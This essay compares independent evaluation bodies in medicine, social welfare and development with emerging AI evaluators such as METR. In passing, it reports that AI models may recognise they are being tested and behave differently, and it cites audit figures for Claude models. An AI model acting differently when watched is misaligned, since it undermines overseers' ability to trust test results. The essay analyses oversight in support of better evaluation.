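# Building Independent AI Evaluation Institutions: Lessons from Medicine, Education, Welfare and Development

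## What an independent evaluation body does

An evidence body is an organisation whose main job is to produce, commission or judge evidence on whether something works or is safe. Medicine, education, social welfare and international aid built such bodies in the decades after 1948, and artificial intelligence has begun to do the same. Their work starts with claims made by people who gain if others believe them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the AI company Anthropic described a model it released in June as "made safe for general use". A hospital that buys software to help its radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) may tell patients that the tool catches more cancer. Either claim may be true, but an outsider cannot tell from the claim alone.

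To believe the hospital, a patient would need to know how many cancers the radiologists find with the tool, and how many they would have found in the same women without it. She might also ask whether the extra cancers would have done any harm, since screening finds some tumours that would never have caused illness (overdiagnosis). The software's accuracy when used alone doesn't answer these questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial on written cases in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% working alone. Doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors who could not scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

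The developer's claim is harder to define. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The case for Fable's general release therefore relies on its safeguards, which pass requests on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same reason for offering the November version to all users. One would need to know whether those safeguards can withstand someone determined to get around them.

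One would also need to know whether the model might do harm without a malicious user. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they conceal, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has considered the threats that matter. A reader who doubts one of these claims has some reason to doubt the conclusion. In its *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

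### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

People use the words "evaluation", "audit" and "monitoring" loosely. An evaluation assesses whether something works or is safe, and the evaluator may have to invent the test. An audit checks stated facts or practices against a standard and ends in a reported conclusion, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its own policy. Monitoring records what happens over time once the thing is in use.

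METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, distinguished evaluation from audit in its September 2026 summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies (METR, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, makes a similar distinction. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers outsiders who confirm a developer's own tests, apply different tests or lend expertise that the developer lacks, and it excludes auditing and regulatory compliance. The Forum also acknowledged a lack of technical standards for testing what the most advanced models can do, so an auditor would have had little to measure those capabilities against.

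Monitoring picks up changes that a single test misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first tested a Google mammography tool on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The tool flagged 54% of the cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. When researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the new data differed enough from the old to require a new cut-off score for suspicious images. But monitoring outcomes does not show managers what difference their programme made, as the evaluation researcher Howard White explained at a seminar hosted by 3ie, a funder of impact evaluations in development.

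### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women in one year without any software and finds 50 cancers. The next year it buys an AI tool and also begins to invite women in their early seventies, who have more breast cancer than younger women. It screens another 10,000 women, finds 65 cancers and announces a rise of 30%. Without the tool, the radiologists would have found 60 cancers in the second year. The tool therefore accounts for only 5 of the 15 extra cancers, a rise of about 8%, and the women's age accounts for the other 10. If the programme had begun to invite younger women instead, the same comparison might have shown no benefit from a useful tool.

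The hospital cannot observe the figure of 60, because it is the number of cancers that would have been found in the second year without the tool. Evaluators call this the counterfactual. A randomised trial estimates it by assigning people or sites by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group. If the hospital had tossed a coin for each of the second year's 10,000 women, about 5,000 would have had their images read with the tool and 5,000 without. The two groups would have been much the same in age and in everything else that affects cancer, including things nobody thought to record. The expected count would then be 30 cancers found without the tool and 32 or 33 with it. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so trials of modest improvements have to be large.

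Swedish researchers ran a large enough trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to figures Sánchez gives from an earlier report of the trial. To check whether AI-supported reading missed more cancers, the researchers also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, since the plausible range ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. It did not show that interval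 cancers fell and, as Sánchez points out, did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The evidence therefore supports the claim that such a tool catches more cancer, but not that it saves lives.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question in Germany without random assignment. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. Their choices made the two groups differ, with the software rating 59.4% of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the comparison group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group. Adjusting for who had read the images and how the software had rated them changed the rates to 6.7 and 5.7, which more than doubled the apparent benefit. Some of the researchers worked for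 Vara, the company that makes the software. The team checked the adjustment in several ways, including a placebo comparison that found almost no remaining bias, and the Swedish trial's result was in the same direction. Still, the German result depends far more on the statistical model being right than a randomized trial's result would.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The Swedish effect size is 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, or 29% more, which sounds larger. When the outcome has no natural unit, as with school tests, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If pupils on a reading programme average 103 points and other pupils average 100, on a test with a standard deviation of 15, the effect size is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2.

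Pre-registration means publishing the question, the outcome and the analysis plan before anyone knows the results. It guards against selective reporting, which researchers often do without any intent to deceive. Suppose a researcher measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment and counts a result as a discovery if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. The probability of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher then reports only that outcome, readers can't see the other 19. The MASAI trial is listed in a public register, and its protocol specifies interval cancers as the main outcome, so readers can compare the plan with the paper.

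Even a good trial is only one study, so evaluation bodies also use systematic reviews, which summarise all the studies on a question. Reviewers set rules in advance for finding and judging those studies. Cochrane, an international network of medical reviewers, mainly produces systematic reviews, and NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, regularly uses them. Sánchez's review is less systematic, because a single author selected the studies and says the selection was not exhaustive.

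An evaluation body also has to judge whether a result from one place will hold in another. White (2022), in *When will we ever learn to learn from what we already know?*, complains that officials want evidence from their own district and from this year, and points out that an apple falls the same way in Bamako as in Birmingham. He wants evaluators to work out why a programme succeeded and use that to judge whether it will succeed elsewhere. The Google tool that needed a new cut-off score is a reason not to be too confident in such judgements. England has chosen to collect its own evidence on AI in breast screening. In November 2026 it launched a £10 million trial set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

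These methods fit the hospital's claim better than the developer's. Nobody can assign a new model to some countries and withhold it from others, then compare the number of disasters. Evaluators instead test what the model can do and how it behaves, and infer what it would do in use. Evaluation awareness weakens that inference, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Mammography software does not have this problem. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was over whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, given this problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's own results for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice by the model in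 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way the behaviour shifted, or how far.

### Fields without an evaluation culture

An evaluation culture is the settled expectation in a field that people will test claims about effects and publish the results. Many respected fields have lacked one. Pearson (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, describes how David Sackett, a doctor in Chicago, realised in 1959 that much of what medical school had taught him was wrong. Doctors chose most treatments based on opinion or convention, so two doctors could advise the same patient differently. White recalls a report from decades later which argued that foreign aid donors were spending billions of dollars a year on projects of unknown effectiveness.

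The people in such a field may all be honest. Staff count what they deliver (patients treated, textbooks shipped) because those numbers are easy to get, and they remember the people who got better. Failed programmes close quietly or change their names, and because nobody publishes the failures, another agency tries the same thing a few years later. An official who asks for a test risks more than they stand to gain, because a good result confirms what everyone already believed, while a bad one embarrasses colleagues and threatens the budget. More research does not solve this by itself. After some 15 to 20 years of rapid growth in impact evaluations, White warned that "doing studies is not the same as learning".

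### Four questions about independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it, who controls its access to information and who decides on publication. Even within a single piece of work, it can be more independent in some of these respects than in others. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee from Anthropic at stake. But METR relied on access to the model through Anthropic's API and on some information that Anthropic supplied. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for publication in Anthropic's system card.

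The company being evaluated can even have the power to block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the METR reviewers made minor changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from the company's own report, on terms that predate embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Their candour counts in their favour, but the veto still matters because the public never sees a vetoed review.

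The power to appoint an evaluator gets less attention than funding and probably deserves more. The Frontier Model Forum assumes that developers decide when to bring in an outside assessor and how deep the assessment goes. A company with that power can choose a sympathetic evaluator, or bring in a tough one too late to affect its decisions, even if it pays the evaluator nothing. As for funding, a Swedish cancer charity, the country's regional cancer centres and the government funded the MASAI trial, so it did not depend on a software vendor for its budget.

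### Credible, funded, influential

Independence is a means to an end, so one can judge an evidence body by whether it is credible, securely funded and influential. It is credible if its opponents accept its findings. The manufacturer of a failed drug may complain, but it argues about what to do next and does not dispute the results. The body's funding is secure if it survives an unwelcome result, and a generous budget in a year without controversy does not show this. The body is influential if it changes decisions, for example when a hospital stops buying a device or a developer holds back a release. A body can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A ministry can praise its rigour and ignore its reports, and a body that does change decisions makes enemies who may try to cut its budget.

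An evaluator's influence is also easy to overstate. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own later tests, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary of the results had counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but this influence extended only to the document, because Anthropic had already released the model.

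### Four waves

In *The twenty-first century experimenting society* (*Palgrave Communications*, 2019), White divides what he calls the evidence revolution into four waves. The first was outcome monitoring, which grew out of the public management reforms of the 1980s and shifted attention from what agencies spent and delivered to what resulted. The second was impact evaluation, including randomised trials, the third was systematic reviews, and the fourth was knowledge brokering, which means getting findings to decision-makers. The sequence is a rough guide, and it fits aid and social policy better than medicine, where researchers were running randomised trials decades before the 1980s. In a later working paper, White called the revolution unfinished because people use more evidence than they did but still neglect and misuse it, and institutions have largely failed to make its use routine.

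## Medicine from 1948 to 2005: drug reviews, Cochrane and NICE

Before the Second World War, a British doctor treating tuberculosis of the lungs could send the patient to a sanatorium, collapse one lung to rest it, or inject tuberculin or a gold compound called sanocrysin. Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) had three committees on the disease from 1920, but Bryder's *The Medical Research Council and treatments for tuberculosis before streptomycin* notes that none of them focused mainly on whether these treatments worked. The Museum of Health Care's *gold salts* lists fever, vomiting and, in many cases, death among the side effects of sanocrysin. Doctors used it until the war although no scientific test had shown that it helped. In 1931 James Burns Amberson and colleagues in Michigan tossed a coin to decide which of two matched groups of patients would receive it, and they saw harm without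 benefit. Lung tuberculosis sometimes improves by itself, and the improvement was credited to whatever treatment the patient had last received.

Streptomycin, an antibiotic that killed the tuberculosis bacterium in the laboratory, reached British hospitals in small amounts after the war. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* explains that some forms of the disease, such as tuberculosis of the brain's lining, killed nearly every patient, so doctors could attribute any survival to the drug. Outcomes in lung tuberculosis varied much more, so doctors needed a comparison group to tell whether the drug worked. The shortage of streptomycin made it easier to justify giving half the patients in a trial bed rest alone.

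Earlier researchers had often formed comparison groups by alternation, treating every second patient, but this let everyone see who came next. A doctor who knows that the next place is for bed rest may hold back a patient he badly wants to save. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* adds that he may change what he tells patients about the trial. Austin Bradford Hill, the MRC's statistician, had seen alternation go wrong in 1933, in a pneumonia study whose groups were so unequal in size that doctors could not have kept to the rule. For the streptomycin trial, he drew up a series of random numbers for each sex at each hospital and had the assignments sealed in numbered envelopes. Chalmers (2010), in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers*, disputes the common view that the trial grew out of statistical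 theory. He argues that Hill chose random numbers mainly to stop doctors from foreseeing, and so influencing, who got the drug.

The trial had 107 patients. After six months, 7% of the 55 given streptomycin had died, compared with 27% of the 52 on bed rest, according to The Clinical Times. The drug's advantage then shrank as resistant bacteria appeared, and later trials combined it with other drugs. Although the MRC could produce a result that was hard to dispute, it had no power over what doctors prescribed. *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015) describes British clinicians who did not adopt all the recommendations from the MRC's tuberculosis trials.

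### Proof of efficacy becomes law

American law went further, but only after two disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a chemical relative of antifreeze killed 107 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe, though not that it worked. When the firm Hynson, Westcott & Dunning applied to sell Lutrexin for premature labour and threatened miscarriage, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the firm that its studies were too poorly controlled to support the claims. The FDA still had to let the drug onto the market, according to a 1973 Supreme Court judgment published by FindLaw.

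Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and pharmacologists told him how far the typical drug study fell short of a controlled one. His bill made slow progress until the thalidomide disaster. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to clear the sedative because its maker had too little safety data, and by late 1961 doctors knew that it caused severe malformations in babies. Kelsey had used safety powers the FDA already had, but the alarm over thalidomide led to a law about effectiveness because Kefauver's proposals were ready. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) quotes the FDA official Robert Temple, who called the demand for adequate and well-controlled studies "a revolutionary requirement".

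The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had already cleared for safety alone. It had accepted 9,457 applications since 1938, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale. The agency could not judge so many by itself, so in 1966 its new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences to judge them. The Academy did the work under an FDA contract, according to the National Research Council's final report, *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969).

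The National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council* describes the method. The Academy assembled 180 specialists into 30 panels, each covering a type of drug. The panels read what the manufacturer submitted, asked it for more, searched the FDA's files and added medical literature they already knew, but they ran no new trials. They judged each claim separately, so a drug sold for five conditions needed five decisions. A committee that included people from industry had written their guidelines. The panels sent in their first reports in October 1967 and their last in April 1969. According to a federal court ruling, *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (Bryant, 1972), they submitted 2,824 reports on about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies.

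The panels examined about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence. They judged only 434 drugs effective for everything the maker claimed. The two panels on heart drugs covered about 300 products and found that many claims rested on flimsy evidence, according to *Cardiovascular Drugs*, a 1970 editorial in the journal *Circulation*.

Far fewer than 70% of the drugs left the market. FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* reports that by 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 pending. The 70% figure counts claims rather than products, and a drug could lose four of its five claims and stay on sale for the fifth. Companies also had years to improve their evidence or rewrite their labels. Even so, about three in ten products that doctors had been prescribing were found not effective.

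### Panalba and the cost of enforcement

One of the failures was Panalba, a combination of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin. Upjohn, its maker, told the courts that 23,000 doctors prescribed it regularly and that patients had taken 750 million doses. All 30 members of the panels on anti-infective drugs concluded that such fixed combinations should come off the market. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, expected about one in five patients to react to the novobiocin, and Upjohn had reported 12 deaths among users.

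Mintz (1969) reports in *FDA and Panalba* that when the FDA tried to act, an inspector searched Upjohn's files and found controlled studies, some at least nine years old, that the company had not handed over as the rules required. In one, a double-blind trial of 50 people with pneumonia, Panalba worked no better than tetracycline alone. Upjohn said that "no valid conclusions could be drawn" from the studies. Prompted by the congressman for Upjohn's home town, the health secretary, Robert Finch, intervened on the company's side, but without success. The panels' chairmen wanted to warn doctors through the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, but its editor refused their paper. The association earned almost half its income from drug advertising in the journal. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the warning instead.

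Upjohn, which stood to lose about $30 million a year in sales, sued and kept selling the drug while the case ran. The company submitted 54 documents as proof, many of them testimonials. Phillips (1970), in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch*, upheld the ban, finding that none of this amounted to adequate and well-controlled research. Congress had already defined the kind of evidence that counted, so the judges did not have to decide which antibiotic was better.

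For most other drugs, the FDA itself caused the delay. It released each panel report only after finishing its own evaluation, and in February 1972 it had yet to evaluate 814 of them. When it classified a drug as "possibly" or "probably" effective, it gave the maker 6 or 12 months to find better evidence and let sales continue. The American Public Health Association sued the agency, and Bryant ruled that the FDA should release the remaining reports at once and that the court should set a deadline for the rest of the work.

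In 1973 the Supreme Court removed another cause of delay when it held, in the Hynson case, that the FDA could refuse a company a hearing if the company had no evidence of the required kind. The Court justified the strict standard by citing Congress's concern that doctors' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous" (judgment on FindLaw). Hynson still won a hearing, because a majority of the justices thought it had submitted enough evidence to deserve one.

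The specialists had finished their reports in under three years, but enforcing them has taken more than half a century. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from May 2026, on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen, and a few cases still open. Drugs in open cases may stay on the market.

### Archie Cochrane's complaint

The American law covered drugs but not operations, hospital stays or ways of delivering a baby, and British doctors had even fewer checks on what they offered. In *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1972), the Scottish epidemiologist Archie Cochrane argued that the NHS paid for a great deal that nobody had tested, and that randomised trials should decide what it kept. For example, he cited a trial in south-west England that found no survival advantage for hospital over home care after a heart attack, at a time when hospitals were opening expensive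 coronary units.

In 1979 Cochrane made a second, more consequential complaint, that his profession should be ashamed of having no regularly updated summary of all the relevant trials, organised by specialty. He also awarded obstetrics a wooden spoon as the specialty that had made least use of trials. Iain Chalmers was then running a research unit on pregnancy and birth in Oxford. His team searched journals by hand for trials and wrote to some 42,000 obstetricians and paediatricians to ask about unpublished ones. The team compiled the results into the Oxford Database of Perinatal Trials, which subscribers received on computer disk from the late 1980s.

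The use of steroids in premature births shows why trial results need to be combined. A New Zealand trial reported in 1972 that giving steroids to women about to deliver early helped the babies' lungs. Several more trials followed over the next two decades, but most were too small to be convincing individually, and many obstetricians did not use the treatment. Together, the trials showed that steroids cut the odds of these babies dying by between 30% and 50%, but nobody combined the results until years after the evidence was available.

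The NHS's new research programme paid for a Cochrane Centre in Oxford, which opened in 1992, and reviewers from several countries founded the Cochrane Collaboration there the following year. The Collaboration had very little money and no official standing. Volunteers, most of them doctors and academics with other jobs, joined groups organised by disease. Before starting a review, they wrote a protocol setting out the question, the kinds of study they would accept, the outcomes that mattered and how they would search. Editors and outside referees criticised the protocol, and the Collaboration published it before the review was done. Two people then usually chose the studies and extracted the data separately, and compared their answers. The groups shared a handbook and software, which made their reviews similar in format and method. Readers could send in criticisms, and the reviewers promised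 to update their work when new trials appeared.

Much of the trust in Cochrane reviews came from the protocol, in which reviewers published their rules for choosing trials before they began. A manufacturer that disliked a review therefore could not easily accuse the reviewers of choosing only the trials that suited them. The Collaboration was also willing to criticise itself. Ole Olsen and colleagues, several of them Cochrane reviewers, checked about 50 new reviews from 1998 and reported in the *BMJ* in 2001 that nearly three in ten had major problems. Where the conclusions went beyond the evidence, they always favoured the new treatment. Shared methods had evidently not removed the reviewers' optimism. Reviewers also could not include trials that companies had kept to themselves, a weakness that became much more visible in the later dispute over the flu drug Tamiflu.

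For its first decade, the Collaboration let review groups take some industry funding if they disclosed it. In 2004, after an open argument among its members, it barred any company with a financial interest in a review's findings from paying for that review. It could afford this because most of its costs were salaries that other institutions paid. Universities and hospitals employed the reviewers, and governments paid for the centres and editorial staff. Subscriptions to the Cochrane Library brought in some additional income. The British government was an especially large funder, and its grants to the review groups ended in 2023.

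### How NICE reached a decision

Cochrane reviews assess whether a treatment works, but not whether a health service should buy it. In the 1990s each local health authority in England made that decision for itself, so patients with the same illness could get a drug in one town and be refused it in the next. The government set up the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) in April 1999 to end this variation. The health department funded it, and the clinical pharmacologist Michael Rawlins was its chairman.

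Ministers, not NICE, chose which drugs and devices it assessed. After each referral, NICE consulted on the exact question, including which patients to consider and which existing treatment to use as the comparison. The manufacturer submitted its evidence, usually with a computer model of costs and benefits. An academic team, under contract to the NHS research programme rather than NICE, reviewed the trials independently and often built its own model. Both sets of work went to a committee of NHS doctors, economists, statisticians and people who could speak for patients and industry, most of whom did not work for NICE. The committee published a draft, invited comments from the company, patient groups and professional bodies, and then wrote its final recommendation.

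The company or one of the other consulted groups could still appeal, but it had to show that NICE had acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached a conclusion that was perverse given the evidence. Members of the appeal panel had played no part in the original decision. If they upheld a complaint, they did not make a new decision themselves but sent the case back to the committee, which could reach the same conclusion again.

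The committee's central measure was the cost per quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in a state that people rate half as good counts as 0.5. Suppose patients on the usual treatment live for 4 years at a quality of 0.6, which makes 2.4 QALYs, and cost the NHS £8,000 each. With a new drug they live for 5 years at a quality of 0.7, which makes 3.5 QALYs, and cost £35,500. (NICE would also discount the later years, which I leave out of the sum here only for simplicity.)

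The drug adds 1.1 QALYs for £27,500, or £25,000 per QALY.

NICE published no threshold at first, though outsiders who studied its early decisions could see that approval became unlikely above about £30,000 per QALY. In 2004 it said it would normally accept a treatment that cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, the committee had to give reasons for approval, such as confidence in the evidence or benefits that the QALY missed, and above £30,000 it needed stronger ones. The imaginary drug falls in the middle band. If the academic team concluded that it extended life by six months rather than a year, the gain would drop to 0.75 QALYs and, at the same price, the cost per QALY would rise to about £36,700. The independent review mattered because a company's assumption about survival could help its case more than any argument it made to the committee.

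The threshold was based on little research. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained a QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing services. By that estimate, paying £30,000 for one QALY from a new drug means that other patients lose more than two. The government nevertheless agreed in December 2025 to raise the threshold range.

At first, local health authorities could decline to follow NICE's advice by saying they lacked the money. From January 2002, a direction from the health secretary required them to fund treatments that NICE had approved in its appraisals, normally within three months. The direction did not cover NICE's broader clinical guidelines. A committee of part-time members could now commit local budgets, but the direction came with no matching money, so managers had to find savings elsewhere. Trevor Sheldon and colleagues,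 writing in the *BMJ* in 2004, found that practice had changed in line with some guidance but hardly at all with other guidance. Doctors followed it more readily when the evidence was convincing and their own profession supported it.

### Beta interferon

NICE's hardest early test was whether the NHS should fund beta interferon and a similar drug, glatiramer, for multiple sclerosis. The drugs reduced relapses, but they were expensive and nobody knew how much disability they prevented over decades. In 2000 the committee's provisional view against funding them leaked to the press. Patients protested, and manufacturers and patient groups appealed. The appeal panel sent the case back, and NICE commissioned a new economic model. In early 2002 the committee still recommended against funding, because the cost per QALY was too high on most reasonable assumptions.

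Although NICE's procedure held, the health department soon decided that the NHS would pay for the drugs. NICE's guidance had invited the department and the companies to find a way of supplying them at an acceptable cost, and the department announced a scheme almost immediately. Researchers would follow thousands of patients for ten years, and the companies would cut their prices if the cost turned out to exceed £36,000 per QALY, a target already above NICE's usual range. When the first results appeared in 2009, patients had done worse than the model predicted, yet the scheme's advisers thought it too early to reduce prices. The economist James Raftery called the scheme a costly failure. The ten-year results, published in 2019, were more favourable to the drugs. Ministers had given patients access without making NICE change its finding, which kept the political choice visibly separate from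 the evidence.

### What each body depended on

The Academy's panels, the Cochrane reviewers and NICE's committee all gained credibility by setting their rules before they knew who would lose. They also all depended on evidence that companies largely controlled. It took an inspector with legal powers to find Upjohn's missing studies, and neither Cochrane nor NICE had an inspector.

The three bodies' funding carried different risks. The Academy had a single contract with an end date, so its panels could condemn popular drugs without worrying about renewal. Cochrane could refuse industry money as long as universities let their staff work for it unpaid and governments paid for the editors. NICE was funded by the department whose ministers had to answer for its refusals, and its budget was safe only while they found it useful to have another body make those decisions.

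The evidence bodies depended entirely on others for their influence. Panalba left the market because a statute defined the proof a drug needed and a court enforced it. After 2002, drugs approved by NICE reached patients because the health secretary had ordered the NHS to pay for them. Cochrane had no such backing and relied on doctors, guideline writers and bodies like NICE to use its reviews. Legal force had limits, since the FDA could delay for years and a minister could fund treatments NICE had rejected.

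## American social programmes from 1968 to 2018: experiments, then an evidence law

In 1968, four years before Archie Cochrane published his complaint about untested medical care, American economists began a randomised trial of a new kind of welfare payment, the negative income tax. It guarantees poor families a minimum income and withdraws the payment gradually as they earn. With a guarantee of $4,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, a family that earned nothing would receive $4,000, and a family that earned $2,000 would receive $3,000 on top of its earnings. Economists on the left and the right liked the idea, but many people feared that families with a guaranteed income would stop working.

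The federal government paid for four experiments to test how income payments affected work. Munnell's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* describes the first, which covered 1,357 households in New Jersey and Pennsylvania from 1968 to 1972, and the largest, which covered 4,800 families in Seattle and Denver and ended in 1982. Across the four, the payments reduced men's work by an average of 7% and women's by 17%. Economists had predicted larger reductions, but in two-parent families, lost earnings could still cancel out 40% to 58% of the extra money the government paid.

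The results had little effect on policy, and some of those that reached politicians were wrong. In 1970, while Congress was considering President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income, officials released early figures from New Jersey which suggested that recipients worked as much as before, or more. Later results contradicted them. Researchers on the Seattle and Denver experiments reported that the payments raised the rate of marriage break-ups by 40% to 60%, and in 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan told the Senate that the break-ups had made him question his support for the policy. Glen Cain reanalysed the data using all five years of results and leaving out childless couples. He found only small and inconsistent effects, though one of the original researchers disputed his choices.

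Economists are still revising these findings. *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) traces the marriage result to Seattle alone, where the random assignment appears to have failed. It also estimates that earlier analysts understated how much the New Jersey payments reduced work by leaving out about half the households. Random assignment gives reliable results only if researchers carry it out properly and analyse everyone who took part.

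Hugh Heclo, one of the conference speakers whose views Munnell summarises, pointed out that no politician or interest group had pressed for the experiments. Economists had wanted them and had chosen the question.

### MDRC and Supported Work

In 1974 the Ford Foundation and six federal agencies set up a nonprofit, the Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation, to run a project called Supported Work. The organisation, now called MDRC, puts the budget at $50 million over five years. Judith Gueron, its first research director and later its president, recalled about $80 million on *The Work Goes On* (2025), a podcast from Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section. Most of the money went to the local organisations that ran the programme.

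Gueron wrote *Fighting for Reliable Evidence* (2013), a history of these trials, with Howard Rolston, who led welfare research at the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* (2015), which draws on the book, she acknowledges that she is not an impartial observer. The book describes a success that she and Rolston helped bring about, although some of its details do not flatter MDRC.

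Supported Work offered 12 to 18 months of closely supervised paid work to people who struggled to find jobs. Mitchell Sviridoff of the Ford Foundation wanted to know whether a New York programme could be repeated elsewhere, and had not planned a randomised trial. Two economists on his advisory committee, Robert Solow and Robert Lampman, insisted on one because they expected the effects to be small. Staff at the community organisations hated the idea of turning away deserving people by lottery. MDRC could offer each organisation millions of dollars if it followed the rules. It also argued that a lottery was the fairest way to share out too few places and that nobody would lose an existing service, and ten sites agreed to take part.

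The trial followed 6,500 people for up to three years. The table gives the share who had a job at some point between the 19th and 27th months after assignment.

| Group | Offered Supported Work | Comparison group | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers on welfare | 49.1% | 40.6% | 8.5 |
| Former addicts | 56.5% | 53.0% | 3.5 |
| Former offenders | 56.5% | 53.3% | 3.2 |
| Young school dropouts | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.0 |

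Only the mothers' gain was too large to put down to chance. But they were the least likely of the four groups to be working afterwards. A manager who judged the programme by participants' employment would therefore have excluded the mothers and kept the dropouts, whom the programme did not help.

Few people acted on the findings, though few objected to them. The programme was expensive, and Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 ended federal interest in it. MDRC concluded that because it had designed the project with other experts, nobody in the welfare system was waiting for the results.

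### How MDRC won over the welfare offices

The Reagan administration cancelled most federal funding for social research, and MDRC dismissed 45% of its staff. Congress had given states more freedom to require welfare recipients to look for work, or to work in return for their benefits. MDRC decided to turn the states' own schemes into randomised trials. It had a $3.6 million Ford Foundation grant to cover more than five years, but no money to pay for the schemes themselves.

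MDRC's staff spent two years visiting 30 states and recruited eight. Welfare commissioners asked whether random assignment was ethical and whether it would disrupt their offices. MDRC pointed to its earlier trials, which had caused no lawsuits or scandals, and offered to train the front-line staff. It used the Supported Work results to show commissioners that they could not measure what their own schemes had achieved by counting the people who found jobs. It also promised to answer questions they cared about, such as the effect on the state budget. The hardest condition for states to meet was paying half the cost of their evaluations.

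MDRC was less open about the fact that many economists believed statistical adjustment made random assignment unnecessary. Gueron writes that its policy was to "pretend there was a consensus" and assume that commissioners would not follow the debate. Luckily for MDRC, the evidence soon supported its position. In 1985 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences and another advising the Labor Department both rejected most studies that lacked random assignment, including an evaluation that had cost the department about $50 million. The next year Robert LaLonde tested the economists' statistical methods on data from the Supported Work trial and found that they did not reliably reproduce the trial's results.

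To keep the trials cheap, MDRC measured results from the states' existing records of earnings and benefits instead of interviewing people. This let it include 28,500 people, but it learned little about anything the records did not cover. Recipients could refuse a special survey but could not opt out of random assignment. Most welfare advocates accepted this because they considered the new work requirements a punishment, and the comparison group was exempt from them.

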